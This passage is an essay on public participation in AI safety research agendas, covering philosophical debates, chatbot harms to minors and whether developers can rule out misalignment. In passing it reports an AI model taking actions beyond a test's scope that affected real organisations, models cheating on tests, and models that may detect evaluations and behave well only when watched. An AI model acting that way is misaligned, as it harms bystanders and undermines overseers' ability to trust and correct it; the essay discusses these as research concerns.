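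In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) makes a more recent case against wide participation in AI governance in general. He argues that it duplicates existing institutions, creates its own moral blind spots, and uses a lot of resources, which itself leads to injustice. He also thinks that the demand for participation has weak grounds and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices behind that demand.

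In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain this last objection. Himmelreich thinks the benefits of participation outweigh its drawbacks where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. He thinks AI does none of these things by itself. A court that buys software, for example, was already coercive. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it.

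That reply is debatable for ordinary software but much stronger for catastrophic risk, because a company that builds a system it might lose control of imposes a risk on people who never bought anything from it.

Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is harder to answer. Governments already decide how safe a nuclear power station must be, and he would rather make such institutions more democratic than add participation. Even *Power to the People?* (2022), which generally favours participatory AI, accepts that democratic institutions and laws are better for some decisions. But a regulator can only weigh the evidence that exists, which depends partly on who set the research agenda.

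### Well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also worries about voters who choose research without knowing what is possible, but he would rather inform them than exclude them. Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote his definition, under which science is "well-ordered" when its choice of problems would win the approval of "an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view". *Science's Social Responsibility*, a discussion of his work, sets out how this conversation would go:

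1. People with different preferences learn about the science, revise their views out of respect for one another, and decide which issues matter and how much.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver what the group wants.
3. A neutral arbitrator draws up several possible research agendas from this information.
4. The group votes for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

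Kitcher asks only that real decisions match the ones this conversation would have produced, even if nobody ever holds it. That makes his standard hard to use. Coefficient Giving could argue that its calls for proposals match what an informed public would choose, a critic could argue the opposite, and neither could prove it. *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* adds that Kitcher's ideal takes too little account of how the organisation of science has changed in recent decades. AI developers run much of their safety research themselves, and a standard based on a hypothetical conversation gives them little reason to change it.

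Participatory action research (PAR) is more concrete than Kitcher's procedure because it involves real people. It is also less balanced, because it starts with those who bear the harm and would protect a small group from being outvoted by the public. Kitcher's procedure would instead protect the public from a small group with a loud complaint. PAR's advocates want affected people to define the problem because professionals often get it wrong, as the planners in Denver did.

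The obvious objection to both is that most people know very little about AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) replies that participants can learn and consult experts, and that many apparently technical decisions, such as which goal to give a system, depend heavily on values. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests giving residents power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks of AI in public spaces, while experts set the technical details within those limits. This seems sensible, but it needs constant checking, because a choice of method can change the purpose of the research, as it did when the James Lind Alliance's partnerships reworded patients' questions to suit a clinical trial.

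### When everyone is affected

An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control could harm anyone, including people not yet born, so no particular community is the affected one. If the PAR principle is taken literally, any research team would then satisfy it, so it can't help in choosing a team. AI researchers in San Francisco, for example, would suffer too, so they are already affected people studying their own problem.

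The best reply is to use a representative sample. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes an arrangement in which interest groups and affected people contribute, but a representative group decides on the final recommendations. This gives the recommendations a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than participation alone would. The arrangement is also closer to Kitcher's model than to participatory action research (PAR), because members of the sample would choose between research agendas without carrying out the research.

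Particular communities would still have something to add, since a disaster that threatens everyone threatens some people more than others. A hospital with old computers is more exposed to an AI-assisted cyberattack than a large bank. People in countries with no major AI developer bear the risk but get little of the profit and have hardly any say over regulation.

Future people cannot be part of a sample. A panel could appoint some members to argue on their behalf, though nobody could check how well those members represented them. Specialists cannot consult future people either, so this is no reason to prefer specialists.

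### A harm nobody has experienced

The AIDS activists' expertise began with their own experience of illness and drug trials. Neither the public nor specialists have comparable experience of losing control of an AI system, though many specialists have at least watched a model cheat on a test.

Near misses give some people a little relevant experience. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Those people might be able to tell researchers how they noticed, how long that took and whether they knew whom to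 call. They would be much less able to explain why the model acted as it did or predict what a more capable model would do.

Advocates of community-based safety use the history of road safety to argue that people also know a good deal about what puts them in danger when official protection fails. In the segregated United States, a Black motorist with a safe car could still find that no hotel for miles would give her a room. From 1936 the *Green Book*, started by the Harlem postman Victor Green, listed places that would. Comparisons between AI and cars usually leave out this history and focus on seatbelts, vehicle design and traffic law. Advocates conclude that people who live with a danger know which tools they need when engineering is not enough. They also regard safety as something people feel and practise, and cite transport workers' devotion to their patron saint, the Virgen del Carmen.

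The *Green Book* is a good reason to ask people what would keep them safe. However, its readers could find out whether an entry was right by driving there, and nobody can correct mistakes that way for a catastrophe that happens once. Feeling safe is also a poor guide to a system that might behave well only while people are watching. The argument for asking people is more convincing for coping with an AI disaster than for preventing one. For example, nurses and water engineers would have useful questions about how a town could manage if a cyberattack shut down its computers for a month.

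### Evidence that developers keep

Much of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous belongs to the company that built it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

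Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic gave METR's evaluators much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable justification if faster development is dangerous, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings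 depended on that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Secrecy of this kind also keeps the redacted evidence from outside specialists, so it is a better argument for wider access than for specialists' control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. A developer will give METR access to its files long before it gives a community group access. The group would therefore need an evaluator who worked for it and could tell it, in general terms, what the secret evidence did and did not support.

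Open models, which anyone can download and examine, avoid part of the problem. More than 45 experts and practitioners discussed them at the Columbia Convening in San Francisco in November 2024. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report the five research priorities that came out of it:

- ways for communities to contribute to safety work
- content filters that will not quickly go out of date
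- shared safety infrastructure
- rigorous safeguards for AI agents
- broader lists of harms

François and colleagues argue that openness lets outsiders check a system and adapt its safeguards to their own language and culture. They also complain that the communities AI harms most have too few ways to take part. The convening was an example, since most of the people who wrote the agenda came from universities, technology companies and AI organisations. Openness also has drawbacks for catastrophic risk, because people can remove the safeguards from an open model and its developer cannot take it back. Examining open models would not reveal much about a stronger model that a company uses only internally.

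### Models that change within months

METR measures progress partly by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A James Lind Alliance partnership takes 12 to 18 months to agree on its questions. If the trend continued, models could complete tasks 10 to 32 times as long by the time a partnership finished. The Massachusetts study's pace would be far too slow for a question about a particular model.

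However, some participatory work is much faster. The People's Panel and the data workers' inquiries took weeks or months. Questions also go out of date at different rates. A question about how one model cheats at coding tests may be obsolete before a panel's second meeting, but people's views on how much danger a company may impose on others should last much longer.

A standing group, like the residents' analysis group in Massachusetts, could respond faster still, because its members would already know the basics when new evidence arrived. But it costs money even when nothing urgent is happening, and its members may gradually start to think like insiders, as some AIDS activists did.

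### How chatbots harm minors

These difficulties are much less serious for a harm that people already experience. Any study involves choices about its purpose, how much risk to accept, what counts as evidence, and which technical method to use. The table compares these choices for a question about present harm and one about catastrophe.

| Choice | How do chatbots harm minors? | Can a developer's evidence rule out dangerous misalignment? |
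|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which harms to study, and whether children should have the product at all | Which decision the evidence is for, such as public release or use inside the company |
| Acceptable risk | How many false alarms to accept for each child in danger whom a safeguard finds | How likely a catastrophe may be before the developer must stop |
| What counts as evidence | Whether interviews and chat logs are enough, or only a trial will do | Who must see the evidence, and which tests would catch a model that hides its abilities |
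| Technical method | How to sample, measure and analyse | How to build the tests and examine the model's inner workings |

Teenagers who use chatbots, and their parents, could set the purpose of the research. A researcher might begin with dangerous medical advice, while a teenager might ask why she has stopped confiding in her friends. Parents and teenagers would probably need separate groups, because many parents would like to read their children's chats, which many teenagers would want to keep private. Researchers could publish both groups' questions and mark those that appear on both lists, as the eczema partnership did with patients and clinicians.

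Families could also decide how much risk to accept, with help from a statistician. In a made-up example, a chatbot has 100,000 teenage users, 100 of whom are in serious danger of harming themselves in a given month. A safeguard that detects 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 90 teenagers who need help and raise 999 false alarms, about 11 for each real one. That many false alarms may be fine if the chatbot only displays a helpline number, but not if it calls the police. Teenagers would also have the best idea of how many of their friends would switch to another chatbot to avoid the alarms.

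Families should share the decision about evidence with specialists. Unhappy teenagers may use chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and depression does not show which caused which. A bereaved parent may be certain of something that a single chat log cannot prove. A convenient measure can also mislead, as T-cell counts sometimes did in the AIDS trials. But families should have a say in which outcomes matter and in whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. Nobody could ethically give children a chatbot to harm them, so the best evidence might come from a company that introduced a new safeguard for a random half of its young users.

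Specialists could then choose most of the technical methods, and teenagers could test the wording of the questions. The families would need pay, a counsellor, rules on consent, and chat logs from the company. They would also need someone with a reason to act on the answer, as the Department for Education had when it asked pupils about AI in schools.

### Whether a developer can rule out dangerous misalignment

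Research on catastrophic AI risk gives an affected community less to do, and the community would have to be a sample of the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, several of them about probabilities. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Another is that, if a model did, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A public group could not check either claim, but it could decide what the claims need to establish. Anthropic considers some kinds of catastrophe more likely to come from its own use of a model than from customers' use. People might therefore reasonably want to see the evidence before staff start using a model, which may be well before it goes on sale.

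The public's strongest claim is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the risk was probably low and that Anthropic had not confidently ruled out misalignment. These conclusions are compatible, and whether "probably low" is good enough depends on values. It also depends on the combined risk from all developers. If five developers each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 5%. A company's report on its own models leaves out this total, so a public group would have good reason to ask for it.

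Nobody can measure such a risk to within one in a thousand. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers may only have taught their models to do well on alignment tests. A numerical limit might therefore mean very little. The group could instead decide whether a developer must stop until it has shown that a model is safe, or may continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

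Specialists would have to decide which tests are informative. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, and few people outside the field could judge whether a particular test avoids this problem. A public group could still set conditions for a credible review, such as evaluators the developer cannot veto and a published description of everything the developer withholds. It might also reasonably ask why Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

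Technical method should stay with specialists, since even the AIDS activists had much less to offer on laboratory science than on trials.

For any of this to work, the group would need time to learn, technical advisers of its own, access to confidential evidence through someone it trusted, and a right to publish its conclusions. It would also need real authority. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, propose research into how to require feedback from a diverse set of people before a powerful system is released, and want public deliberation to have "real power and control" over decisions. By contrast, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes public-sector institutions that have become very good at recording what communities tell them without letting it limit what they do. An AI developer could similarly record a public group's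 worries every month and still release its model on schedule.
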